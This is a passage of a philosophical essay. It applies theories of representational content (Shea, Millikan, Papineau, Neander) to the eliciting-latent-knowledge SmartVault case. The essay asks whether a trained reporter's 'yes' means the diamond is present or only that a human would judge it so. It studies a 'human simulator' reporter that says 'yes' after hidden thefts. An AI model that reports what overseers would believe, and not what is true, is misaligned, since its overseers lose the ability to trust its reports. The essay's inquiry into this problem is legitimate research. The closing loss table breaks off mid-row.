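The trainers collect labels only as a means of getting a reporter that tells them the truth about the vault, including when they can't check it. On Shea's definition, a robust outcome can be a task function because somebody designed the system to produce it, even if no feedback stabilised it. He imagines a robot that finds its way to a power source from many starting points and uses the energy to blow itself up. Learning from feedback would hardly sustain this behaviour, but the robot's designer can still make it the robot's task.

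By the same reasoning, if the trainers design the reporter to be right about the diamond, and it is right across a range of inputs and conditions, then being right about the diamond is one of its task functions. This reverses the result of Shea's rule for deriving content from a task, because the correlation that most directly explains success is now between "yes" and the diamond rather than between "yes" and a human's judgement.

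The reporter could have both tasks. Shea accepts that functions from different sources can conflict in one system. If we used a glow worm as a switch to turn on the heating after dark, he suggests, its function in the heating system might conflict with the functions evolution gave it. If the human simulator has both tasks, its "yes" after an undetectable theft succeeds at agreeing with people and fails at being right. Shea's definition doesn't rank the two tasks, so appealing to design gives the world reading some support in his theory without excluding the human-judgement reading.

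Ruth Millikan's theory accounts for design differently. A thing's proper function is roughly what earlier things of its kind did that helps explain why it exists. Something new, such as the first reporter anyone trains, has no earlier things of its kind, so *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) allows it to inherit functions from whatever produced it. An item has F as a derived proper function if it came from a device that had the function of bringing about F in those circumstances, and that normally does so by producing items like this one.

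Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, illustrates this with sea otters. A young otter learns what to eat from its mother, through a mechanism whose general function is to get it to eat whatever she eats. If she eats sea urchins, the state the young otter acquires has the derived function of making it collect and eat sea urchins. If she eats abalone, the same mechanism produces a state with the derived function of making it collect and eat abalone. A derived function can be new in its details. A honeybee's dance may point in a direction in which no bee has ever found nectar, but it still has the function of sending other bees that way, because the general function of a dance is to send bees wherever it points.

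Millikan extends this to human purposes. An intention has the function of bringing about whatever the person intends, and the things people make to carry out an intention inherit functions from it. In an example from *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, someone who uses a screwdriver to drive a particular screw into a particular piece of wood gives the screwdriver the derived function of driving that screw. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* defends the idea against critics who think a theory based on past selection can't account for new functions, or for thoughts about recent things like democracy.

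The SmartVault's trainers intend to get true answers, and through training the reporter inherits from that intention the function of giving true answers about the diamond. The simulator's "yes" after the theft fails to perform that function. This doesn't yet settle what the answers mean, because for Millikan that also depends on the system that uses them.

### An intention that training fails to carry out

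If the training yields a human simulator, the trainers haven't got what they wanted. Millikan thinks a thing can have a derived function even when its makers fail in this way. Her example is a can opener so defective that it can't be forced to open a can, which is still a can opener because that is what it is for. If it was built on a new principle, it needn't resemble one that works. She also has no objection to Christopher Robin calling his home-made train brake a brake, though he says it hasn't worked yet. On this view, the simulator is a defective truth-teller.

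The verdict is less secure in light of a footnote in the same paper, where Millikan says that derived functions can have borderline cases, which arise when whatever produced the item has partly failed. The simulator fits this description quite well, because training was supposed to turn the trainers' intention into a truthful reporter, but it produced something that is truthful in the easy cases for a reason the trainers didn't want. It may therefore be vague whether the simulator's function is to tell the truth about the diamond in every case or only in cases like those in its training.

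Shea's theory is stricter, because design gives a system a task function only if the system robustly produces the intended outcome. Suppose the training had gone so badly that the reporter answered "yes" to everything. On Millikan's theory, it could still have the task of telling the truth and be failing at it, but on Shea's it would have no such task, since its answer would be the same whatever the input. The simulator, by contrast, gives true answers about many different videos and courses of events, including thefts, and goes wrong only when people would. Shea says that a system can malfunction and can have task functions it is "no longer able to perform", but the simulator was never able to detect hidden tampering. He doesn't say how wide a range of conditions a system must succeed in. The natural reading is that the simulator has the task of telling the truth and malfunctions in the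 hard cases. Someone could insist, though, that its task is to tell the truth only where a person could, which it does perfectly.

The trainers' doubts don't undermine the design argument. Anyone who has read Christiano and colleagues knows that this training might produce a simulator, but people can intend a result they aren't sure they'll achieve, as a darts player does when aiming for the bullseye.

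Defenders of the argument should worry more about how much it makes the meaning of the answers depend on the trainers' purposes. A second laboratory might want to forecast what customers will believe about their vaults, yet collect the same labels, run the same training and end up with the same weights. According to the design argument, its reporter has the function of saying what people would judge, so the same "yes" after the same theft is a success in one laboratory and a failure in the other. We treat tools this way, since the same steel bar can be a paperweight in one office and a doorstop in another. It is less clear that we should treat meaning this way if we hoped to learn what the answers mean from the training itself.

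### Whether the content is the reporter's own

Shea's definition of task functions includes designed functions, which he recognises as real because they resemble the other kinds. He then sets them aside because he wants to explain the origin of content using only facts that don't already involve content. A designer's intention is already about something, so it can't be part of that explanation.

Shea's reason for setting design aside doesn't count against using it here, because the trainers' thoughts about diamonds had their content before the reporter existed. But because he sets it aside, he says little about how designed functions work, so his theory gives no firm answer about the simulator. Millikan doesn't need to set design aside, because she explains intentions themselves by proper functions. On her account, the chain from the reporter back to its builders continues into the evolutionary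 history of their capacities to form intentions.

Content borrowed from the builders may still seem to belong to them and not to the reporter. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the Brains Blog post, made a related complaint about language models. He pointed out that engineers also adjust simple controllers until the controllers guide behaviour successfully, and that in both cases a human judges the success.

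Coelho Mollo and Millière call a state's meaning intrinsic if it doesn't depend on anyone interpreting the state, and a representation basic if its meaning doesn't derive from other meaningful states. Human sentences have intrinsic meaning but aren't basic, because they get their meaning from thoughts. Marks that ants happen to leave in the sand have neither feature, even if they spell a word. The reporter's answers, like sentences, could have intrinsic meaning without being basic. Their meaning would come from the trainers' intentions, but it would remain if every trainer forgot the project, much as a can opener is still a can opener after its maker dies. Someone who accepts this can allow that Kryszak's controllers have simple contents too.

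The design argument should not rest on the trainers simply declaring what the answers mean. Shea notes that a person can give a representation content just by intending it to mean something, as a database programmer does, and that this kind of content doesn't depend on task functions. The trainers could declare that "yes" means the diamond is there, but they could also declare that a coin landing heads means the same thing. The coin would then be wrong about half the time when the diamond was missing, even though it had nothing to do with diamonds. A designed task function requires more than a declaration, because the system has to produce the intended outcome robustly and its internal states have to help explain how. The direct translator meets this requirement wherever the predictor is right about the diamond, while the human simulator meets it only where people are right too.

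## The case that the users of the answers fix their meaning

The SmartVault's overseer will ask whether the diamond is still there and act on the reporter's reply. She may not have written any of the labels or helped design the reporter. But on Millikan's theory, what she does with the answers may matter more to their meaning than anything the labellers or designers did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan even held in 1989 that the production of a mental representation is irrelevant to its content.

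### Why a hen's call means food

Millikan set out the theory in her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* and gave a shorter version in her 1989 article "Biosemantics". On this theory, a representation stands between a producer that makes it and a consumer that responds to it. The two can be different animals, like a beaver that slaps the water with its tail and the nearby beavers that dive for cover, or parts of one animal, like a frog's eyes and the system that aims its tongue. In either case, according to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, the producer and consumer have co-evolved.

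*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) applies the theory to the call a hen makes when she finds food. Millikan assumes that the call's only useful effect is to bring the chicks to the food so that they eat. This effect explains why hens still make the call and why chicks still run to it. But running to the hen feeds a chick only if there is food where she is. The chicks' past successes depended on that condition, so the call means that there is food here now. It also has directive content, roughly "come here and eat", because its function is to make the chicks come. Millikan thinks many simple animal signals both describe and direct.

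The call would mean this even if hens were usually wrong. Millikan gives the example of the reflex that shuts the eye when something comes close. It may go off uselessly many times for each time it protects the eye, but animals still have it because of the useful blinks. Dretske's theory requires much more reliability, because by his definition a state that indicates food never occurs without food.

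The condition also doesn't have to cause the signal. Dretske discussed bacteria with internal magnets that pull them down, away from surface water whose oxygen would poison them. He worried that the pull might represent either the direction of oxygen-free water or just the direction of magnetic north. The blog post *Ruth Millikan's Biosemantics* (2007) quotes Millikan's reply that the systems reacting to the pull need "only that the pull be in the direction of oxygen-free water". Magnetic north as such doesn't help a bacterium. DeLancey, in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, points out that the oxygen doesn't influence which way the magnets point.

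Another example in the same blog post applies directly to the reporter. A small, swift image on a toad's retina represents a bug, because the toad snaps at whatever produced the image and gets fed only if it was a bug. Millikan supposes that a male hoverfly has a nearly identical lens that makes the same kind of image, but in the hoverfly the image represents a passing female. So two devices can produce the same signal in the same way, and its content can still differ if the systems that respond to it have different functions.

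Critics have asked which conditions this method leaves out of the content. The chicks also needed air, but it would be absurd if the hen's call were partly about air. Millikan answers that the content includes only conditions that vary with the signal according to some rule, and the air is there whether or not the hen calls. A harder objection concerns conditions that do vary. A frog that catches an infected fly gets no benefit from it, so perhaps the frog's signal should mean "uninfected food". Papineau's version of the theory addresses how many of the conditions that help a consumer belong in the content.

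### Papineau on desires and learned states

According to Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016), if a consumer whose biological purpose is to achieve an end E responds to a representation R with behaviour B, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B achieves E. Vervet monkeys look up when they hear one of their alarm calls, which protects them if an eagle is coming. That call therefore means "eagle", even if the monkeys that give it are mostly reacting to clouds and low-flying aeroplanes.

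In people, the consumers include desires. Papineau treats a desire as a mechanism whose specific job is to bring about whatever would satisfy it. Thirst has done its job when water gets into the body, even if the stomach is too unwell to use it. A belief's content is then the condition under which acting on the belief satisfies the desire it serves. The Encyclopedia reports Papineau's example of somebody who wants food and goes to the fridge. The trip satisfies the desire only if there is food in the fridge, so the person's belief is that there is food in the fridge.

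Tying content to a specific job keeps some later consequences out of it. The frog's signal belongs to the system that catches prey, and that system has done its job once it has caught the fly, whatever happens in the stomach. Likewise, if the overseer wants to keep the diamond, the reporter's "yes" doesn't become false when the diamond market collapses. This doesn't obviously deal with the infected fly, since the infection came before the catch, but Papineau would presumably say that the catching system did its job there too.

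Evolution didn't select any genes for thinking about SmartVaults, so Papineau needs to explain how learned states get their functions. He accepts Millikan's derived functions, which let a new combination of familiar elements inherit a function from the system that combines them. He also counts learning as a kind of selection. Within one lifetime, a learning mechanism keeps some responses and drops others, and each response it keeps has the function of producing the effects that led the mechanism to keep it. Finally, habits that children pick up from their parents can spread because they help the people who have them.

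The overseer's desire to keep this particular diamond is new, and Papineau's early theory had trouble explaining the content of new desires. The Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree wearing two carrots for horns. If no one has had this desire before, no past success can have given it its content. Papineau can reply that the concepts in the desire got their contents from older desires and beliefs, though the Encyclopedia asks why he shouldn't then explain every desire this way. The reply seems good enough for the overseer's desire, because people have long wanted to keep valuable things.

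### The scoring step and the overseer

During training, a program compares each of the reporter's answers with its label and calculates how to adjust the weights. If this scoring step is the consumer of the answers, then "yes" seems to mean whatever must be true for that answer to score well, which is only that the label is "yes". This would support the human-judgement reading, or the stranger view that the answers are about labels.

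Once the SmartVault is in use, the answers go to the overseer. Suppose she leaves the vault alone when the answer is "yes" and sends in guards when it is "no". In Papineau's terms, R is the "yes", B is leaving the vault alone and E is keeping the diamond. Leaving the vault alone keeps the diamond only if the diamond is in it, so C is that the diamond is there. It doesn't help the overseer if somebody watching the footage would merely think it was there. So if she is the consumer, the world reading applies to both the human simulator and the direct translator.

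The scoring step can count as a consumer even though it isn't an animal and has no mind. Papineau's consumers include the part of the visual system that takes in signals about edges and builds representations of whole objects. The scoring step also responds differently to "yes" and "no", and its responses have large effects.

Still, the scoring step is a poor consumer of the reporter's answers, because it does its job just as well when an answer is wrong. A chick that runs to a false call, by contrast, has wasted its effort. The scoring step's job is to move the weights so that later answers agree better with the labels, and most of that movement comes from answers that disagree. There is no condition C such that a "yes" under C helps the scoring step succeed and any other "yes" makes it fail. The scoring step also already has the label, so it doesn't need the answer as a guide to the label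 or to anything else in the vault, just as a teacher marking a geography test doesn't need a pupil's answer to find out the capital of France.

The teacher does learn from the answer how much geography the pupil knows. If we say that the scoring step likewise uses the answer as evidence about the reporter, then the answer would be about the reporter's own weights. That is not one of the candidate meanings, and it does not support the human-judgement reading.

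The reporter and the scoring step also show no sign of the mutual adaptation that Millikan describes. Chicks still run to the call because running to it fed earlier chicks. The penalty formula, however, stays the same throughout training, and no success with the reporter's answers explains why the scoring step responds as it does. The scoring step is more like starvation in the history of the frog. Starvation helped to determine which frogs survived, and so which signals frogs have now, but it never used those signals.

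If this is right, the reporter's answers have no consumer during training. This exposes a gap in Papineau's theory, though it doesn't refute the argument from Shea's theory, which needs no consumer. In Papineau's examples, the same successes shape both the producer and the consumer, so the producer's function fits the consumer's needs. Here, the labels shaped the producer, and the overseer's needs influenced it only through the trainers' plans. Papineau's account of learning gives the reporter the function of agreeing with the labels, but his rule for content implies that its answers mean whatever makes the overseer's actions succeed. He should probably let the overseer's success fix the meaning, since he derives the producer's function from what the consumer has to achieve, but none of his cases forces him to choose.

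### The overseer's first day

When the trainers hand over the reporter, the overseer has never used it. Millikan and Papineau both explain content by past successes, and the overseer and the reporter have had none together.

The overseer has a long record of acting on beliefs. Millikan describes a person who believes there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The belief can help the person stay dry only if the umbrella is there, and evolution and learning have adapted human decision-making to beliefs that work like this. If the overseer hears "yes" and comes to believe that the diamond is in the vault, her belief has a definite content on the first day, just as a bee's dance does when it gives a distance and direction that no earlier dance has given.

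This gives the belief content, but it isn't clear that the reporter's answer has the same content. People who read tea leaves also form beliefs with definite contents, but the leaves don't mean anything, because no process shaped how they fall to suit the reader. The trainers did shape the reporter for the overseer's use. So on the first day, the consumer argument has to rely on the argument about design, on which the reporter has a derived function that comes from its builders' intentions.

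After some months of use, the reporter's answers no longer need a borrowed meaning. Suppose nobody has told the overseer what the reporter's green and red lamps mean. She tries various responses and finds that sending guards when the lamp is green nearly always wastes their time, while ignoring a red lamp sometimes leads to an empty vault. She settles into sending guards only on red, and the laboratory keeps the reporter in service because this works. Her habit and the lamp now both persist because of successes that depended on where the diamond was. On both theories, green has come to mean that the diamond is there, without anyone having to declare it.

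So the reporter's signals can acquire or change meaning while all its weights stay the same. Millikan accepted something very similar when she gave the same retinal image different contents in the toad and the hoverfly, though some readers will take this consequence as a reason to reject the theory.

The overseer's months of experience might include no hidden thefts, in which case a green lamp always coincided with what a person would have judged. The same coincidence made the training so hard to interpret, but it is less of a problem here, because we are asking why leaving the vault alone on green worked out well. It worked because the diamond was there. A person's opinion of the footage contributed nothing to that success, whereas during training it produced the label.

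### A signalling game with two receivers

David Lewis and Brian Skyrms studied signalling without appealing to biological functions. Papineau observes that they too identify a signal's truth condition with the circumstances in which the receiver's response achieves the receiver's ends. A small game in this style shows how the content of "yes" varies with the receiver.

Let w be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it isn't. Let h be 1 if a human shown the footage and the actions would judge that the diamond is there, and 0 otherwise. The reporter is the sender. The direct translator sends "yes" when w = 1, assuming the predictor has the facts right, and the human simulator sends "yes" when h = 1.

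One possible receiver is the overseer, who leaves the vault alone if the answer is "yes" and sends guards if it is "no". She gets a payoff of 1 if her action suits w and 0 otherwise. The other is a broker who bets on what a panel of viewers will say when they see the footage. If the answer is "yes", he bets that the panel will say the diamond is there, and if it is "no", that the panel won't. He gets 1 if his bet suits h.

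For a receiver i who responds to "yes" with the action a, the content of "yes" is the set of states in which that action pays:

C_i = {(w, h) : u_i(a, w, h) = 1},

where u_i is the receiver's payoff.

| State | Overseer's payoff from acting on "yes" | Broker's payoff from acting on "yes" | Direct translator sends | Human simulator sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1, h = 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
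| w = 0, h = 1 (hidden theft) | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| w = 1, h = 0 (misleading camera fault) | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| w = 0, h = 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |

For the overseer, acting on "yes" succeeds in the first and third rows, so "yes" means that the diamond is there. For the broker, it succeeds in the first two rows, so "yes" means that a human would judge the diamond to be there. We can work out both meanings without knowing what either reporter sends. If the broker consulted the direct translator, it would therefore be the reporter that misrepresents, because its "no" after a hidden theft would lose him his bet.

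The scoring step has no column because it involves no action that could succeed or fail. A point awarded whenever the signal matches the label would be a score for the sender.

The overseer's real stakes are lopsided, and this affects how bad a reporter can be before she gives up on it. Suppose that there are ten thefts in a thousand nights, that guards who come on the night of a theft always recover the diamond, and that a missed theft costs her 100 while a needless call-out costs 1. Never sending guards would cost her 1,000, and sending them every night would cost 990. If four of the thefts are hidden and the human simulator also raises five false alarms, following it costs 405. Even if nine of the ten thefts were hidden, following it would cost 905, so she would still do well to use it. The success of the arrangement would still depend on the diamond's being there, and the simulator's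 "yes" would be false on the nights of the hidden thefts. (The simulator saves her only the trouble of studying the footage and the plan, since by construction she would reach the same verdicts herself.)

Paul Pietroski's objection to consumer theories applies well to the human simulator. He imagined creatures called kimu, whose only enemies, the snorf, hunt them in the valley at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu notice red things and approach them. These kimu climb the hills to see the red sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf. Consumer theories imply that the state red things cause in these kimu means "no snorf here", even though a kimu in that state would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Pietroski thinks the state obviously means "red". By the same reasoning, the simulator's "yes" would be about how the footage looks to people, because that is what it responds to.

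Millikan accepts the verdict about snorf. She argues that we must distinguish the properties a state represents from those that cause it, since a tortoise can presumably represent something as food although being nutritious is invisible. Papineau replies that the verdict sounds wrong only because we imagine the kimu with ordinary eyesight, which serves many purposes. If a state served many purposes, its content would be the condition that ensured success in all of them, which might well be redness.

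His reply has an odd consequence if the overseer and the broker use the same reporter. Both of them benefit only in the first row of the table, so "yes" would mean that the diamond is there and that people would judge it to be there. But the broker is an unusual user. Insurers, police officers and buyers would mostly want to know where the diamond is, and adding them to the game wouldn't change the content that the overseer gives the answer. A museum that cared only about what its visitors believed would be in the broker's position.

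The world reading thus depends on what the users want. Christiano and colleagues describe people who want the diamond itself to be safe, so they aren't content with footage that looks good. The consumer argument is strong for those people, and using labels from people who can be fooled doesn't weaken it.

### What "yes" means in English

The word "yes" was in use long before anyone trained the reporter, and Millikan explains the meaning of words by their history too. Speakers keep using declarative sentences because hearers often respond by forming true beliefs. Hearers keep responding this way because it often gives them useful knowledge. If too many of the sentences they heard were false, they could never learn the language.

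Grindrod applies this account to language models. On this view, an utterance gets its meaning from its lineage, and the speaker need not have any particular thought while producing it. But the word's established function must help explain why the word appeared. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand fails this test. Grindrod thinks a program that picks each word by looking only at the word before it also fails, because its analysis of language is too shallow to capture why people use the words they do. A large language model learns from an enormous record of people using words for their purposes, and Grindrod argues that it becomes sensitive to those purposes and produces words partly because of them.

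The reporter seems to pass this test whether it is a direct translator or a human simulator. It learned to print "yes" from labels in which people used "yes" to answer questions about the diamond, and either kind of reporter continues that usage. Its "yes" therefore has the ordinary English meaning, so the simulator's "yes" after a hidden theft is false. Christiano and colleagues also treat it as false.

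Sceptics about language models have several replies, but not all apply to the reporter. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. Grindrod answers that statistical analysis can uncover features nobody marked in the data, and cites experiments in which researchers recovered parts of speech and other grammatical information from the internal states of BERT, a language model. This defence matters less for the reporter than for a language model, because the reporter's predictor learned from camera footage.

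Other sceptics hold that a speaker must have certain intentions. Saul Kripke required anyone who uses a name to intend to refer to whatever earlier speakers used it for. Intentions also seem to settle which meaning of an ambiguous word is in play, or what someone means by "that". Grindrod admits that such words need more work. Theories that dispense with intentions often appeal to gestures or tone of voice, and a language model has little or no access to these. But a reporter that only says "yes" or "no" takes its subject from the question, and the overseer who asks the question knows which diamond she means.

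A more serious worry comes from Grindrod's own caveat that a word's function explains a model's use of it differently than it explains a person's. A person usually says "yes" to get a hearer to believe something. The reporter outputs it because answers like this one matched the labels during training, when no hearer believed or did anything as a result. The reporter's "yes" is probably still the English word. A child who learns to say "thank you" only because it earns praise has still said "thank you", and the word "empty" on a fuel gauge means empty even though the gauge has learned nothing.

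The fuel gauge also shows that a device can produce a meaningful word by doing very little, so the word's meaning reveals little about the device. Millikan distinguishes an expression's function in the public language from the functions a particular speaker's purposes add to it, and she notes that the two can conflict, as when somebody lies. The reporter's "yes" could likewise be false as English and still be correct as a signal.

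Suppose an engineer had wired the reporter's screen backwards, so that it showed "no" whenever it should have shown "yes". An overseer who knew no English would learn to leave the vault alone when she saw "no". On Millikan's theory, "no" would come to mean, as a signal between the reporter and her, that the diamond is there, though it would still mean the opposite in English. When the wiring is correct, the word's English meaning and its meaning as a signal agree for an overseer who wants the diamond, but they differ for the broker.

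The users of the answers don't fix the meaning of the reporter's internal states, because the overseer never uses those states and the conventions of English don't apply to them. Consumer theories do, however, apply inside a single system. The later stages of the reporter respond to states in the earlier stages, much as the object-building part of the visual system responds to signals about edges. What those earlier states mean depends on what counts as success for the later stages, which could be printing a true answer or printing the answer a labeller would give. Training gave the later stages whatever purpose they have.

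## Which cause of the label did training select for?

Whether the later stages of the reporter have the job of printing true answers or of printing the answers people would give depends on what training selected for. This is hard to say because the label has a whole series of causes, and in the easy cases they all line up:

diamond → video → human judgement → label → loss → change of weights

The reporter's answer also comes from the same video, but through the predictor's state, and the loss compares that answer with the label. Everything that feeds into the loss helped give the reporter its current weights. Shea's preference for direct contributions favours the label, though he doesn't apply it that strictly in his own examples. Other philosophers use different principles to choose between such causes.

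### Selection of and selection for

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* a thing from selection *for* a property. *From Toys to Games* describes the child's toy he used to illustrate this. The toy contains balls of different sizes and colours, and four platforms with holes that get narrower from top to bottom. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. If the smallest balls are all green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size, because colour doesn't affect whether a ball fits through a hole.

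The distinction rules out some candidates for what the reporter's "yes" means. Suppose the pedestal contains a pressure plate whose readings nobody looks at. Throughout training, the reporter's "yes" would coincide with a high reading on the plate. But the reading would have no effect on any label, so training wouldn't select the reporter for agreeing with it.

The diamond and the labeller's judgement both affected the weights, the diamond by way of the judgement. If the diamond had been missing in an easy case, the labeller would have noticed and the label would have been "no". If the labeller had judged differently, the label would also have been different.

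The frog that snaps at small dark moving things raises the same difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, frogs got fed *by* detecting small dark things, so neither the detecting nor the feeding was a mere side effect. In Karen Neander's example of a longer chain, a change in haemoglobin increased an antelope population's uptake of oxygen. This let the antelopes move to higher ground, where they found better pasture, became healthier and left more offspring. Evolution selected the change for all of these effects.

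Goode and Griffiths (1995), in *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction*, therefore objected to using the distinction to choose between complementary descriptions. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* argues that both the usual appeal to Sober and this criticism of it misapply his analysis. Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini attacked the notion of selection for a property altogether, and Sober defended it against them in 2010. But even if Sober is right, his distinction only separates causes from properties that merely accompany them, so choosing between two causes in the same chain requires another principle.

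### Several routes to one thing

Philosophers have argued for decades about how far along such a causal chain content lies. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, separates this dispute from another, about how the object is represented. Certain cells in a toad's midbrain fire when a worm goes past. The dispute about how the object is represented asks whether the cells represent the worm as a worm, as a snack, or as something long and thin that moves lengthwise. The dispute about distance asks why they are about the worm rather than the worm-shaped image on the toad's retina. Both disputes arise for the reporter. Its "yes" might be about real diamonds or about anything that looks like a diamond, and it might be about the pedestal, the video of the pedestal, or somebody's opinion of the video.

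Dretske had hoped his magnetic bacteria would be a simple example of an organism making a mistake, since a bar magnet held near them can lead them up to their deaths. But if their magnets only indicate the local magnetic north, the bacteria have made no mistake. Dretske concluded that an organism with only one way of detecting something has no clear capacity to misrepresent it.

The answer changes if an animal can detect the same thing in several ways. Garson imagines a kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight or by sound and can learn new signs of them, such as a smell. The rat's snake-state is about the snake, because that is what the signs have in common. It can't be about one particular image, because a sound produces it too, or about a fixed list of images and sounds, because the rat may add to the list. Barry Loewer objected that the list closes when the animal dies, because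 learning stops. Garson replies that the content was never a list, because the rat's mechanism has the function of responding to whatever signs it learns.

The reporter also answers "yes" to many videos with different lighting and events, so its answer isn't about one pattern of pixels. But the videos labelled "yes" share something besides the diamond: a person judged that the diamond was there. The causal routes from the diamond run through thousands of different videos, but they all pass through human judgement before they affect any weights. The rat's routes have no such shared step outside the rat. And while the rat learns new signs of snakes, gradient descent picks up whatever goes with a "yes" label. So Dretske's argument counts against the answer being about pixels, but not against its being about human judgement.

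### Neander's argument for nearer contents

Neander thinks the frog's signal means that something small, dark and moving is there, not that food is there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her main reason is that evolution can only select a system for a sensitivity it has, and nothing in a frog's visual system responds to whether a thing is nutritious. The frog's sensitivity to small, dark things spread because they were often nutritious, but Neander treats this as background and not as part of the signal's content. She also says her view fits the science of vision, in which surface features come first. Frogs can still make mistakes on this view, since a frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand.

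Neander needs a further rule to avoid concluding that a frog's signal is about the image on its retina. Suppose evolution selected a system for responding both to a remote cause C and to a nearer cause P. The signal's content is C if responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the reverse. The frog responds to small dark things by responding to patterns of light, so its signal is about the small dark things.

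A theory that favours nearer causes doesn't support the human-judgement reading, because the reporter works from the predictor's state and has no access to what the labeller thinks. The labeller's opinion affects which weights survive, but it never triggers an answer. On Neander's principle, training can't have selected the reporter for responding to opinions, because the reporter never responded to any. The opinion explains why the response lasted, as nutrition does for the frog. A defender of the human-judgement reading could reply that a video can have the property of looking to people as if the diamond is there, and that the human simulator responds to this property whether or not anyone is watching. That seems right, but it makes the answer a claim about the video.

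It is doubtful that Neander's rule about means carries the content past the video to the pedestal. The reporter does respond to what is on the pedestal by responding to the video, but the rule applies only if responding to the video was useful just as a means of responding to the diamond. The frog met that condition, because a pattern of light on its retina did nothing for it unless there was something in front of it to catch. A video that looked right would have earned a "yes" label whatever was behind it, because the labeller had only the video and the action sequence to go on. The training set doesn't show this difference, since the trainers kept deceptive videos out of it, but such a video would still have been labelled "yes".

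Even if the rule picks out a cause at the pedestal, "yes" might mean only that something diamond-like is there. "Yes" would then be true if someone had swapped the diamond for a convincing fake, but false if a corrupted camera showed a diamond on an empty pedestal. The case for including "diamond" in what the reporter means may be stronger than the case for including "nutritious" in what the frog's signal means, because being a diamond makes a stone sparkle, whereas being nutritious doesn't make a fly small or dark.

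Garson describes a thought experiment by Peter Schulte that has the same structure. In it, certain insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads have evolved to snap at the red ones because toads need potassium. Since the potassium causes the colour, Neander's theory seems to allow that the toad represents potassium. Schulte meant this as an objection, and he would say the toad represents the colour because it is the more immediate cause. Anyone who accepts that the toad represents potassium can also accept that "yes" is about real diamonds.

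All of this applies most naturally to events that have already happened. In Christiano and colleagues' code for the training procedure, the reporter answers from a state that includes both the earlier and later footage. Once the reporter is in use, people will also ask it about plans that the vault hasn't carried out, but a diamond's being in the vault tomorrow can't cause an answer today. Neander's theory covers only perception, so it would have to be extended to apply to these forecasts.

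### Replies in favour of the more remote cause

Shea reports an earlier argument of Neander's that a frog makes no error when it snaps at a small black thing that isn't a fly, because nothing in its detection mechanism has gone wrong. This argument bears on the human simulator because, after an undetectable theft, every part of the simulator also works exactly as it did in training.

Shea rejects the inference. Some functions depend on the surroundings, so they can fail in the wrong surroundings even when every internal part works properly. He also thinks the contents Neander assigns explain failure badly. Suppose a toad moves to a place full of small black moving things that aren't flies. It will do badly there, and the obvious explanation is that it mistakes them for flies. If its states meant only that small black things were moving about, they would all be true, and we couldn't explain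 its failure as a mistake.

The toad fails by the standard that shaped toads, which was getting enough to eat. The simulator might go on answering "yes" while thieves empty the SmartVault, but it would not fail by the standard that shaped it. A labeller shown the tampered footage would also answer "yes", so the simulator's loss would be as low as ever. The failure harms the owner and the overseer, so Shea's argument favours the diamond only if their purposes count towards the reporter's function.

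Manolo Martínez and Marc Artiga reach remote contents differently, by asking what explains why the candidate properties occur together. Being small, dark, mobile and nutritious go together in the frog's pond because the things with these properties are flies, so on their view the frog's signal means that there is a fly. In the reporter's training, the video, the judgement and the label agreed because the diamond was there. This is perhaps the best argument for the world reading that uses only facts about the training, and not the trainers' intentions or the overseer's needs.

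Shea's counterexample is a rainforest frog that spawns in small pools of water, nearly all of which are in pitcher plants. The frog finds the pools by the look, smell and usual location of the plants, and the plants explain why these signs go together. But a pool somewhere else would serve the frog just as well, and Shea thinks that content depends on what makes the behaviour succeed, so he concludes that the frog represents the water. If success for the reporter is agreement with the label, then the diamond corresponds to the pitcher plant and the label to the water. Someone who thinks that the reporter succeeds by being right about the vault will reject this comparison, but they need a reason other than the training to think so.

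Nicholas Agar proposed that the frog's signal means "small, dark, moving frog food", which includes every property that contributed to selection. The reporter's "yes" would then mean both that the diamond is there and that it looks to people as if it is. This makes the simulator's answer false after a hidden theft. But it also makes the direct translator's "yes" false when the diamond is safe and a camera fault makes it look stolen, which is hard to accept.

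### What mistaken labels reveal

So far the labellers have always been right in the easy cases, and simple arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose each reporter gives a probability of 0.99 to the answer it favours. A standard loss is −ln p, in nats, where p is the probability the reporter gave to the labelled answer. The loss on a question is then −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01005 nats if the reporter agrees with the label, and −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.605 nats if it disagrees.

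Suppose 10,000 questions all have correct labels. The human simulator and the direct translator agree with every label, so each has a mean loss of about 0.010 nats. They also do equally well on each question, which matters more than the equal averages because it means that telling the truth would never have given a lower loss than agreeing with people, or the reverse.

Now suppose that in 100 of these questions glare on the glass hides the diamond, and people wrongly say that it has gone. The simulator would make the same mistake, so it agrees with all 10,000 labels and its mean loss is still about 0.010. The translator says that the diamond is there and disagrees with 100 labels. Its mean loss is

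(9,900 × 0.01005 + 100 × 4.605) / 10,000 ≈ 0.056 nats.

Over the whole training set, the gap between them is 100 × (4.605 − 0.010), or about 460 nats.

The advantage disappears if the mistakes are unpredictable. Suppose the labellers judge every video correctly, but click the wrong button 100 times at random. Both reporters favour the true answer over the label on those questions, and both have a mean loss of 0.056. No reporter could have a lower expected loss with random slips at this rate, because 0.99 is then the right degree of confidence.

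A wrong label can also be predictable even though no one believed it. The software fault that recorded "no" for long questions might spoil 100 labels. The simulator would do no better than the translator on those questions, because people judged them correctly. A third reporter that predicted the recorded label, including the fault's effect, would be more accurate than both.

| Labels in the training set | Direct translator, mean loss | Human simulator, mean loss | Label predictor, mean loss |
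|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 100 wrong because of glare | 0.056 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
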